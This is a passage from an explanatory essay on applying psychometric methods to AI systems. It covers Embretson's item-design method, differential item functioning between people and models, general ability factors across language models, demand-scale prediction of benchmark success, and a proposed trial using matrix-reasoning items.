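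Embretson's method could therefore be combined with a language model, with the item structure fixing the mental steps and the model writing the text. This would help most with verbal items, for which Embretson had theories of difficulty but no program that could write the text. In 2024, Luo and Yang wrote that researchers still had to develop such a combination, and that existing uses of GPT to write personality questions were closer to cloning. The designer would also have to check that the model had followed the structure, because a harder word or an ambiguous sentence could change an item's difficulty without changing the planned steps.

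## Whether a test score means the same for a machine as for a person

The trials of generated items show that a program can write a good matrix test for people, but Yang and Kunda doubt that such a test measures the same thing in a machine.

Yang and Kunda start from the fact that psychologists inferred intelligence from how people's scores on different tests vary together, as Spearman did with *g*. A machine may get the same score as a person on a matrix test for a different reason. They therefore want evidence that the underlying mechanisms are the same or equivalent in every case before anyone describes the machine's score as a measure of the same ability.

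People would not always meet that standard. Some solve paper-folding items by imagining the fold and others by describing the pattern in words, but psychologists give them the same test. People who reach a score in different ways still have a lot in common, and testers rely on this without thinking about it. For example, a lawyer who has passed the bar exam usually knows not to invent court cases. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that publicity about language models' bar exam results encourages misplaced trust. It mentions three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

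### Would a better-designed test help?

Even if a test met all four design requirements, its scores might not mean the same for a machine as for a person. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) reports that a small program written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003 scored relatively well on many IQ tests. Psychologists had designed those tests carefully, but they had designed them for people.

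The requirements rule out some unwanted causes of a high score. Varied items make memorising a template less useful, and a check for confounds can catch a leak like the one in RAVEN's answer options. But designers decide what an item measures by studying people, and the same item may measure something else in a machine. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, give the example of processing speed. Fast thinking goes with high ability in people, so psychologists treat speed as a sign of intelligence. Smaller language models, however, are usually faster than larger ones without being more capable. A speed test could meet all four requirements and still rank many models in the wrong order.

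People and machines also prepare differently for a test, and good items cannot remove that difference. Unlike people, the networks of the late 2010s had trained on huge numbers of test-like items. Today's general-purpose models usually take a matrix test without special training, which makes the comparison fairer. Their training data may still include similar puzzles, since many aptitude tests are public.

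### Items that favour one kind of test-taker

Test publishers face a milder version of this problem when they compare groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of a language. Their standard for a fair comparison is *measurement invariance*, which does not require everyone to solve items in the same way. It requires that group membership make no difference to the answers once ability is known:

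P(answers, given θ and group) = P(answers, given θ)

An item that breaks this rule has *differential item functioning* (DIF), which means that test-takers of equal ability have different chances of solving it depending on their group. In IRT terms, the item's difficulty or discrimination differs between the groups. Suppose the black-square item has a difficulty of 0.5 for people but 2.5 for models, because models have trouble seeing the stripes. A person with an ability of 1.5 would have a 73% chance of solving it, and a model with the same ability only a 27% chance.

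A difference in scores is not enough to show differential item functioning (DIF). If models reasoned less well than people, they would do worse on every item, and the items would be working as intended. The tester has to compare test-takers of equal ability, but the estimate of ability comes from the items being checked. Testers usually pick *anchor* items that seem to work the same way in both groups and use them to put everyone on one scale. It is hard to say which items could serve as anchors for people and machines.

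DIF is common even when all the test-takers are language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' results on the same benchmarks in different languages. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, an average of 48% of items differed significantly in difficulty between English and another language. On MMLU the figure was 32%, and for Swahili it was 69%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty was enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Poor translations may explain some of this.

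Researchers have compared language models with people by testing whether models can replace human volunteers in trials of new test items. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can reproduce much of the human order from easy to hard, but how well they do so varies widely between subjects and tests. Their difficulty estimates can also be far off. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 units for items whose difficulties ranged from −2 to 2. Rating every item as average would have given a typical error of about 1.15 if the difficulties were evenly spread.

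When ten models took a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items, the items consistently appeared easier than they were for students. A constant shift like this could mean only that the models were more able. A change in the order of difficulty is better evidence of differential item functioning (DIF), because a difference in overall ability would not change that order in the one-parameter item response model.

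*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an extreme case. Its 85 items cover 17 visual tasks, such as counting the regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, despite doing well on reasoning and coding benchmarks. These items would strongly favour people in a test of general ability that also covered reasoning and coding, but in a test of vision alone, the same results would only mean that the models are poor at visual tasks.

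### How current models do on matrix tests

Yang and Kunda's 2023 claim that no AI system had shown visual abstract reasoning comparable to people's is now out of date for at least one kind of test. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) gave 21 models 1,391 visual puzzles of five types, including matrices. Some puzzles use geometric shapes and others use images of real objects. The researchers adapted many of the shape puzzles from public aptitude and civil-service exams, and wrote all the real-object puzzles themselves. Twenty adults also did 30 puzzles each, with no time limit.

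| Test-taker | Abstract matrices | Matrices of real objects | Abstract 3D visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.3% | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 85.1% | 80.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80.1% | 80.1% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3% | 89.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1% | 86.3% | 23.8% |
| Average of 17 other models | 28.9% | 46.0% | 28.1% |

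GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as people on abstract matrices. People scored 88.3%, but that figure is based on only 60 answers and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the 3-point gap between them and the model means little. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. The researchers changed the shapes, counts or orientations in existing puzzles, but some of the originals may have been in the models' training data.

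GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the other columns are a reason not to interpret its matrix score as one would a person's. Yang and Kunda explain that Raven's matrices are so useful because people's scores on them correlate highly with their scores on other intelligence tests. GPT-5.6 Sol matched people on abstract matrices but got at most 50% on 3D visualisation, where people got 85%. Someone who knew only its matrix score would probably have expected a closer result. Claude Opus 5 scored 40 points higher on matrices of real objects than on abstract ones, while people scored 8 points higher. The two sets do not match item for item, so the abstract matrices may also have been harder in other ways.

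Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also looked for the cause of mistakes. They asked five models to describe each of 209 puzzles before solving it, and used another model to check the descriptions. The older GPT-4o solved about 2 of the 16 puzzles it had described wrongly. Claude Opus 5 solved about 27 of 30 such puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol about 28 of 32, nearly the same rates as when their descriptions were right. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

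The newer models may do some of their reasoning before they write the description. The checker may also have failed descriptions over details that did not matter, and the researchers warn against relying on its negative results. Either way, a model's written description is weak evidence of how it solved the puzzle, which makes it harder to supply the evidence about mechanisms that Yang and Kunda ask for.

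### Which machines to compare

A person's test score also gets its meaning from comparison with a population. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the average of a defined group of people. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has defined such a population for language models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of a few originals. Researchers also disagree about whether a model counts as one test-taker or many, since different instructions can make it answer like different people.

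The design effect applies to related test-takers as it does to related items. Suppose a researcher has 600 models, 20 derived from each of 30 originals, and results within a family correlate at 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 600 models give an estimate of the average only about as precise as 57 unrelated models would.

Even a comparison between two models may not be fair. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 law questions in MMLU and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer can raise a model's average score more by training it on legal texts than on chemistry texts. They see no reason to think that knowledge of law is a better sign of general intelligence than knowledge of chemistry.

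### Do models' abilities go together?

If researchers infer intelligence from correlations among people's scores, they can look for the same correlations among models. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 models and 12 tests made from HellaSwag, GSM8K, Winogrande and parts of MMLU. The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people on a wide range of mental tests. A single general factor explained 66% of the variation in the models' scores, while in people it usually explains 40% to 50%.

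Part of the difference comes from the tests. Long tests have less random error, which raises correlations, and the average correlation fell to 0.63 among the six shortest tests. Similar tests also correlate more highly, and none of the 12 tests was spatial. But in people, verbal tests from the Wechsler intelligence scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the models' abilities do seem to be more closely linked than people's.

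This partly answers the individual-differences objection, because models also differ in a general way that one score can summarise. It does not show that the cause is the same as in people. Researchers have also found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. An obvious cause in models is that more training and more parameters improve nearly everything at once. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor may largely reflect how much computation went into training.

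The more specific abilities also grouped differently than expected. Ilić and Gignac used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, to predict four groups: reasoning, mathematics, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. That model did not fit. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading. These two abilities are also strongly correlated in people, at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren. Another analysis, cited by Wang and colleagues, found three groups among 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The groups evidently depend on which models and tests a researcher includes.

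Ilić and Gignac call the factor they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test needs new problems, while an achievement test measures what someone has already learned. Language models have learned from so much text that it is hard to know what is new to them, and none of the 12 tests used matrices or other figures. Ilić and Gignac also discuss psychologist Douglas Detterman's proposal that experts write a new set of IQ tests for computers. At the proposal's harder level, programmers could not add data or algorithms to suit the questions.

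### Giving machines the human tests

One response is to accept people as the standard and test machines as broadly as psychologists test people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, adapt human tests for each, and score each ability out of 10. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

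GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. It got 7 points for reasoning about new problems. This category includes the kind of abstract reasoning that ARC-AGI measures with puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. For induction, the part of this category most like matrix items, it got 2 of 4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against relying on the total alone, because a system with no long-term memory could score 90 points despite having a form of amnesia.

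Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a similar plan in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They also list ten abilities, but they would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the system. The tasks would stay private, vary in format and difficulty, and each target a specific ability. These requirements cover much of what Yang and Kunda ask of a human test.

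An AI system's score can depend on the tools it is allowed to use. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3 got 35.5% of abstract matrices right by itself and 46.8% when it could run code and crop or rotate the images. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, though they accept that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

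The main problem with both plans is that their categories come from research on people. Psychologists treat reasoning and reading as separate abilities because some people are much better at one than the other. Ilić and Gignac could not find four such separate abilities in models, so a profile of ten scores may not describe ten separate abilities. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers must test for measurement invariance before they interpret a machine's score as a human trait, and that AI needs its own constructs.

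Burnell and colleagues avoid part of this objection by measuring what a system can do rather than how it does it. The claim that a system outperforms 70% of adults on a set of tasks is true or false whatever the mechanism. But they also expect a system that beats the typical person on all ten abilities to do well in many real-world situations. A long history of research supports such predictions for people, but researchers would still have to check them for AI systems. Burnell and colleagues say that their tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

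### Tests for any kind of subject

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want to measure people, animals and machines on the same tasks, using tests that are not based on people. In their approach, *universal psychometrics*, the designer first defines an ability mathematically and derives the difficulty of each task from the task itself, without having to test a population. For a series of letters, for example, difficulty can depend on the length of the shortest program that produces the series, with an allowance for the program's running time.

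The task stays the same for every test-taker, but the interface changes. A person might see shapes on a screen, a program might receive numbers, and an animal might get food for correct choices. A fair interface must not give away or hide information about the task.

People and simple learning programs did the same exercises in an early prototype test, and the people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the test did not measure intelligence properly, and offer several possible reasons, such as patterns that were too simple. Their conclusion is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the test is independent of people, because they judged a mathematically defined test partly by whether it ranked people above simple programs.

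The interface can also change how hard a task is without hiding anything. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how Taylor Webb and colleagues translated Raven-style matrices into grids of digits for language models, which could consistently pick the right answer. People seem to find text harder than pictures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives an average human score of 81% on RAVEN's pictures. On matrices made of letters and other characters, nine people averaged 43% when they chose among eight options. The items differed and the group was tiny, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

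Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would test each subject under different settings, such as different interfaces, and count the best result. That result depends on how thoroughly the tester has searched, and a tester who knows people well will probably find good settings for them sooner than for a new kind of machine.

### Whole learning tasks as the items

Yang and Kunda propose a solution based on the origin of intelligence tests. The French education ministry hired Alfred Binet to find out which children were suited to modern schooling, so his test compared children's ability to learn with that of their peers. In Yang and Kunda's view, the machine equivalent of a test item is a whole learning task, in which a system trains on one set of problems and is tested on another. The result for that item is the system's overall accuracy.

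The different versions of PGM could serve as items of this kind. They become harder as the test problems move further from the training problems. Barrett's network, for example, scored 63% when only the pictures were new, but scored at chance when the rules about shape colour were new too. A tester could compare systems by the hardest version each can solve.

Training on similar problems would then be part of the test instead of an unfair advantage, and every system would get the same training set. The four design requirements would apply to the tasks instead of single questions.

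The proposal works better for networks trained from scratch than for language models, which may have learned much of a task before the test begins. As a partial remedy, Sühr and colleagues mention training every model further on the test task before comparing them. This evens out practice on the task but not what the models learned earlier, and it requires access that developers may not give. The tester could instead put the training examples into the model's instructions, but then the test would measure only learning within one session.

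Training a system separately on each of 30 tasks would also take far more work than asking it 30 questions. Yang and Kunda accept that no single set of tasks suits every current AI system, and would limit each test to one kind of problem for now. Their proposal does not fully answer their original objection, because two systems can learn a task equally well for different reasons.

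## Predicting what makes items hard for AI systems

Embretson's weights came from people's answers, and the same features may not make an item hard for a machine. An extra rule makes a matrix harder for people partly because they have more to remember, whereas a language model can write down each rule as it finds it. Overlaid figures had no clear effect on how many people solved an item, but they might make it too hard for a model that processes images poorly. A designer applying Embretson's method to AI systems therefore has to go back to its first stage.

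The designer needs a theory of what makes one type of item hard for AI systems, stated as features that a program can set. The features have to vary independently across items so that the designer can tell which ones matter. The designer then tests a varied group of models on the items, uses the results to estimate how much each feature affects difficulty, and checks whether those estimates predict the difficulty of new items.

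As of December 2026, no published AI benchmark appears to have completed all of these steps, so Yang and Kunda's 2023 remark still seems to hold. A few projects have completed some.

### Benchmarks that use part of the method

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) borrows from test design in the most general way. It adapts evidence-centred design, an approach from educational testing in which a test is a way to collect evidence for a claim about someone's ability. Benchmark builders answer a 20-question worksheet to describe, justify and support each decision, from the definition of the ability to the scoring. Liu and colleagues filled it in for three existing language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, but did not build a new one. They found poorly defined abilities and many choices that nobody had justified. A builder using the worksheet would have to explain why an item calls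 on the intended ability, but the worksheet contains no procedure for predicting how hard the item will be.

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, came closer. They cite Embretson, and their program generates eight kinds of visual puzzle, including paper folding and mental rotation. It varies features that should affect difficulty, such as the number of folds, separately from features that should not, such as colour. Thirty people each answered 40 items, and 18 models answered all 800.

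People averaged about 80% and did worse on items that the program had designed to be harder. The models' accuracy stayed between 20% and 45% at every level of difficulty. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models lack the basic operations the puzzles require. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence about which features make items hard for a model. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 33%, and random guessing would have averaged 23%. When a model is mostly guessing, no feature can lower its accuracy much, so the features' weights will be close to zero whichever theory they come from. The models are also old by now, and newer ones might do worse as the items get harder.

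In the same study, Sinha and colleagues measured how much of a model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) fell on the correct option while it reasoned about 200 items. This is roughly comparable to the eye-movement recordings behind the theory of how people solve matrices. More attention to the correct option was associated with more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.34. However, a model might attend to an option because it has already chosen it, so the correlation is only a hint about how the model reasons. Researchers can make such measurements only on models whose internal workings they can inspect.

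*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025), a set of logic puzzles, comes closest to applying Embretson's method to AI test-takers. Each puzzle describes several people by attributes such as the colour of their socks and the music they last listened to. A series of statements, applied in order, then changes these attributes (for example, everyone in green socks listens to electronic music). After the last statement, the model has to work out one attribute of one person.

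The program sets three features independently: a complexity level *d*, the number of statements *N*, and the percentage of statements *ρ* that affect the person in question. The rest are distractions. The researchers crossed five levels of complexity, four lengths and seven percentages, for 140 combinations. Thirteen models each tried 100 puzzles per combination, and nine others tried ten. For each of the 22 models, Kaiser and colleagues then fitted:

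P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β₀ + β₁d + β₂ log₁₀N + β₃ρ + β₄ρ²

This closely resembles the linear logistic test model that Embretson used. The main difference is that every person in her analysis shares one set of weights, while each model here has its own. If the models' weights had agreed, a single scale of difficulty could have been used for all of them. The table gives the weights for five models. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows how many times longer a puzzle must be to add as much difficulty for the model as raising the complexity from 3 to 10.

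| Model (Kaiser and colleagues) | Weight of complexity | Weight of length | Equivalent lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.39 | −5.11 | 3.4 times |
| o3 | −0.22 | −4.26 | 2.3 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.41 | −9.15 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.29 | −2.75 | 5.5 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.17 | −0.46 | about 390 times |

These differences are large enough to change which of two puzzles is harder. By the fitted weights, a puzzle with complexity 10 and 20 statements is harder for GPT-5 than one with complexity 3 and 50 statements, but easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no single ordering of the puzzles from easy to hard would fit both models.

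Some of this comes from the test conditions. The researchers limited each puzzle and its answer to a total of about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached this limit on 268 of the 350 puzzles with 250 statements, compared with 32 for GPT-5. Gemini's weight for length therefore partly measures how many tokens its reasoning uses. Qwen3-1.7B's weights are small at least partly because it failed most puzzles anyway.

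The weights also can't show which feature of the complexity level makes a puzzle harder, because raising the level adds people, attributes, possible values and conditions all at once. Most models did worst when about a quarter to a half of the statements were relevant and the rest were distractions, and they did better with either fewer or more relevant statements. A designer who gave distractions a single weight, as Embretson did for the number of rules, would have missed this pattern.

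Kaiser and colleagues took their three features from a theory of human working memory, and they described its use for language models as an analogy. They did not test people or use the weights to predict results on new kinds of puzzle. Still, their study shows that a researcher can use a generator and a few thousand puzzles to estimate feature weights for AI systems.

### An audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain tried to explain the difficulty of existing items. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU's 14,042 questions, then used regression to predict each question's difficulty from nine features of its text. Two features use words that signal logical operations to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning the question needs. Two measure how complicated the sentences are. The other five measure the share of named people and places, the rarity of the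 words, how concrete they are, how deeply the meaning is nested, and the use of negation.

The nine features explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Noise in the difficulty estimates doesn't explain this low figure, because estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99. Other predictors did better, as the table shows. The table's figure for the nine features is slightly lower than 3.57% because it is based on predictions for questions that the researchers left out of the fit.

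| Predictors (Paquin and Jain) | Variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% |
| Nine text features | 3.3% |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8% |
| Text encoder | 12.7% |
| Subject label only | 13.5% |
| Text encoder and subject label | 16.0% |

The text encoder is a small neural network that turns the question and its options into a list of numbers. Its result of 12.7% is better read as another point of comparison than as a ceiling on how much of the difficulty anyone could predict from the text, which is how Paquin and Jain treat it. Knowing only which of the 57 subjects a question came from works slightly better, and combining the subject with the encoder works better still. A stronger encoder might also do better.

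In MMLU, a question is harder when its most tempting wrong option closely resembles the right one. This result is relevant to Embretson's method because her model had no features for the answer options.

### Why MMLU is a weak test of the method

The 3.57% is hard to compare with the 79% that Embretson's features explained for Raven's items, because those items are all matrices and none depends on knowing a fact. MMLU mixes law, chemistry, history and many other subjects, and a question can be hard simply because few models have learned the answer. Two questions about the capitals of different countries could have identical scores on most of the nine features but differ greatly in difficulty.

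Such a mixture makes any set of features look like weak predictors of difficulty. MMLU's item difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24 units, or a variance of about 5. In a matrix test with equal numbers of one-, two-, three- and four-rule items, Embretson's weight for the number of rules would produce a variance of about 0.64, only about 13% of MMLU's. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the calculation shows how much a feature's apparent strength depends on the other items in the pool. Paquin and Jain note that text features typically explain 10% to 30% of the variation in difficulty when all the items are of one kind.

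The features are also indirect measures of what a model has to do. The number of reasoning operations correlates at 0.985 with question length, so it mostly measures length. The longest chain of operations is less closely tied to question length, but on another benchmark, MATH, it did not track human-assigned difficulty levels after the researchers controlled for question length. When a program generates the items, it sets the number of steps, so the designer doesn't have to infer it from the wording.

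The audit therefore gives good reason to doubt that anyone can judge an MMLU question's difficulty from its surface features, but much less reason to doubt that a designer could build items of predictable difficulty.

### Separate abilities within MMLU

In their audit, Paquin and Jain also tested whether one score can summarise MMLU. They used the benchmark designers' own division of the items, with 3,153 in 19 STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and 10,889 in the other 38 subjects. A statistical model with a separate ability for each group predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability. The two abilities are therefore distinguishable, but they correlated at 0.965, so they share about 93% of their variance. For most purposes, a single score would lose little information.

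More important for a designer, the features that make items hard differed between the STEM questions and the other subjects. The clearest difference was in the effect of named people, places and organisations. STEM questions with more of them tended to be harder, but they made no difference in the other subjects.

The strength of the evidence for such differences depends on whether questions are treated as independent, because MMLU's effective sample size is closer to its 57 subjects than to its 14,042 questions. When Paquin and Jain treated every question as independent, differences as large as those in the nine weights had about a 2 in 10²⁵ probability of arising by chance. When they used a test that accounted for the grouping of questions by subject, the probability was 6%. Of the nine differences tested individually, only the one for named entities remained significant under the stricter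 test, with a probability of 1.4%.

A similar check weakens one of the paper's practical warnings. Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 22% were not among the 50 best at STEM. About the same share were missing from the top 50 on random groups of whole subjects with no connection to STEM.

Between 30% and 45% of the questions behaved noticeably differently for the Mixtral, Solar or Yi families than for Llama models of similar overall ability. Difficulties estimated from 99 early models correlated at 0.83 with those from 606 more recent ones. Random error alone would have limited that correlation to about 0.97, so the order of difficulty mostly, but not completely, carried over to the newer models. Even the recent group consists of models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2, which are far behind today's best.

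### Demand scales

The most developed attempt to predict which items an AI system will solve also starts from existing benchmarks, but it uses judgements about what each item requires instead of features of its wording. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026) defines 18 scales for these judgements. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it.

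Each scale runs from 0, where the item doesn't require the ability, to 5 and above. A written guide describes every level and gives three example items for each. A puzzle that asks where a girl will look for a marble someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess, such as 75% for a question with four options.

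GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample of the items and then agreed on a level for each. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only items that have no higher level on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. IRT similarly gives a 50% chance of success when ability equals difficulty. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should solve about half of the items at level 4.3 and more of the easier ones. A model's profile consists of its abilities on all 18 scales.

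A model's profile depends only on its own answers and the ratings, so adding other models to the analysis does not change it, although this can change an IRT ability. Adding more hard items would lower the model's average score but should not change its profile much.

The curves rest on strong assumptions, however. Each fit includes an artificial point where success is zero at level 20, and this point has half of the total weight. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend on an assumption about levels that have no items. Keeping the items where one scale is highest also doesn't isolate that scale, because another scale can be just as high. If a model fails questions rated 4 for both chemistry and logical reasoning, the failures lower its estimated ability on both scales, whichever caused them.

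### How well the scales predict success

To predict whether a language model will solve an item, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, rather than using the profile directly. Each statistical model takes an item's 19 ratings and estimates the chance that its language model will solve the item. The researchers compared these statistical models with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One uses averaged word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to make these predictions.

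The table shows how often a predictor gives a higher chance of success to an item the language model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 0.50. The averages give more weight to more accurate language models.

| Predictor (Zhou and colleagues) | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
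| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings have no real advantage on familiar tasks, but their advantage grows as the new items become less like the old ones, as we would expect if the ratings describe something general about an item. The estimated chances of success were also close to the actual success rates on average, differing by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

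The predictor's score dropped most for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, when it moved from familiar tasks to new benchmarks. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models, and today's best models are much stronger than o1.

A predictor using only six of the scales did almost as well as one using all 18. The ratings can therefore be useful for prediction even if they don't reflect 18 separate abilities.

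Wang and colleagues found that language models badly underrate the difficulty of hard exam questions, but this may not apply to GPT-4o's ratings of what items demand. Their models had to guess how students would do, while GPT-4o compared each item with a description and examples. The results on new benchmarks are also evidence that its ratings contain real information. Still, if GPT-4o consistently misjudged the hardest items, the top levels of each scale would be the least trustworthy.

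Other researchers have since extended the idea. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) converts demand levels into estimates of how many people in the world would solve an item. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) defines its own 18 capabilities and assumes that each extra level multiplies an item's difficulty by the same amount. This treats the levels as evenly spaced, just as Embretson's formula treats the number of rules by giving it a single weight. The even spacing has yet to be checked against people's results.

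### Demand scales and Embretson's method compared

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the linear logistic test model as an inspiration. Both approaches explain an item's difficulty by what the item requires, but they differ at almost every step.

| Step | Embretson | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | A theory of how people solve one type of item | A general list of abilities and areas of knowledge |
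| Scoring items | The blueprint fixes the features in advance | A language model rates finished items |
| Separating features | New items in which the features vary independently | A selection of existing items in which one scale is highest |
| Estimating effects | One set of weights for all test-takers | Separate curves and a separate predictor for each model |
| Using the result | Generating items of a chosen difficulty | Predicting success on items that someone else wrote |

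The third row matters most for explaining why models fail. Two of the correlations between scales are above 0.8, and both involve the ability to form new concepts. When a model fails items that are high on several scales at once, the ratings can't show which demand caused the failure. Embretson faced the same problem with published matrix tests and solved it by building items in which the demands weren't correlated. Zhou and colleagues recommend adding more items that depend on only a few demands, which would help separate their effects.

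The approaches also treat a shortage of ability differently. Embretson's formula adds up an item's features, so having few rules can offset being abstract. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low, and the surplus in the third does not help. Either view could be right for a given type of item, and finding out which would require items in which the two demands vary separately.

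Demand scales apply to any text question, so a developer can use them to check which abilities a benchmark requires before running it. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on many other abilities. Embretson's method covers only one type of item at a time and takes several studies for each. But a program can use an item structure to write another item of the same kind, which it can't do with just a rating of 4 for logical reasoning.

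### A trial with matrix items

Matrix items would be a sensible place to try the full method on AI systems, because the human weights already exist for comparison. A trial could cross five features:

- the number of rules, from one to four
- whether the item is abstract, in Embretson's sense that the figures in different cells don't match up directly
- whether the figures overlap (a one-rule item would need a second figure that never changes)
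- whether irrelevant attributes vary at random
- whether the wrong options closely resemble the right one.

The first three features come from Embretson's model. Random variation is included because it made items much harder for people in Wang and Su's trial, and the options are included because of the MMLU audit. Crossing the five features gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 item structures, so ten items from each would make 640.

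About 400 adults could each take 32 items, no two from the same structure. Each structure would then get 200 answers, enough to estimate its difficulty to within about 0.3 units if half the people solve it. About 40 models would take all 640 items. The models should come from as many developers as possible, because closely related models and repeated runs of the same model add little information.

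The models would also take each item as a text description, to separate seeing from reasoning. Figures can't overlap in a description, so if overlap makes the pictures harder for a model, that added difficulty should disappear in the text version. More rules should make items harder in both versions. The models would also be given the answer options alone, to check whether they can pick the right one without seeing the problem, as models could in RAVEN.

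For a single model that solves about half the items, 640 answers would be enough to estimate the weight of a yes-or-no feature to within about 0.3 units either way, and so to detect an effect as large as Embretson's weight for abstract items, 0.784. For a model that solves 98% of the items, the margin would be about 1.1 units, too wide to be useful. The researchers would need a pilot, and probably items with more than four rules for the strongest models. Otherwise those models might solve nearly every item, which would repeat the problem of *Mind's Eye* at the other end of the scale.

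The researchers would have to commit to their predictions in advance. They could estimate the weights from 48 of the structures and publish a predicted difficulty for each of the other 16 before any model or person tried them. They should also publish simpler predictions, such as one based only on the number of rules and another based on demand ratings. If the five features don't predict difficulty better than these, the extra theory isn't justified.

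A reasonable target is for the features to explain 75% of the variation among the 16 new structures. In Luo and Yang's simulation, that level of accuracy made an adaptive test only about eight items longer. With only 16 structures, however, a result of 75% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 40% to 90%, so a second round with new structures would be worthwhile.

Last, the researchers would predict the results of models released over the following year. They would keep the weights unchanged, use a few items to estimate only each new model's overall ability, and predict its results on the rest.

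### Results that would count against the method

The theory would fail most clearly if its predictions for the new structures were poor. That would mean it had left out something important about what makes matrices hard for AI systems, or that the features combine in ways a weighted sum can't describe.

Another would be large differences between models' weights. If one shared set predicted results much worse than a separate set for each model, items would have no common order of difficulty. A designer could then build a ladder for a single model, but not one for comparing models. Results on the logic puzzles of Kaiser and colleagues suggest that this is a real risk.

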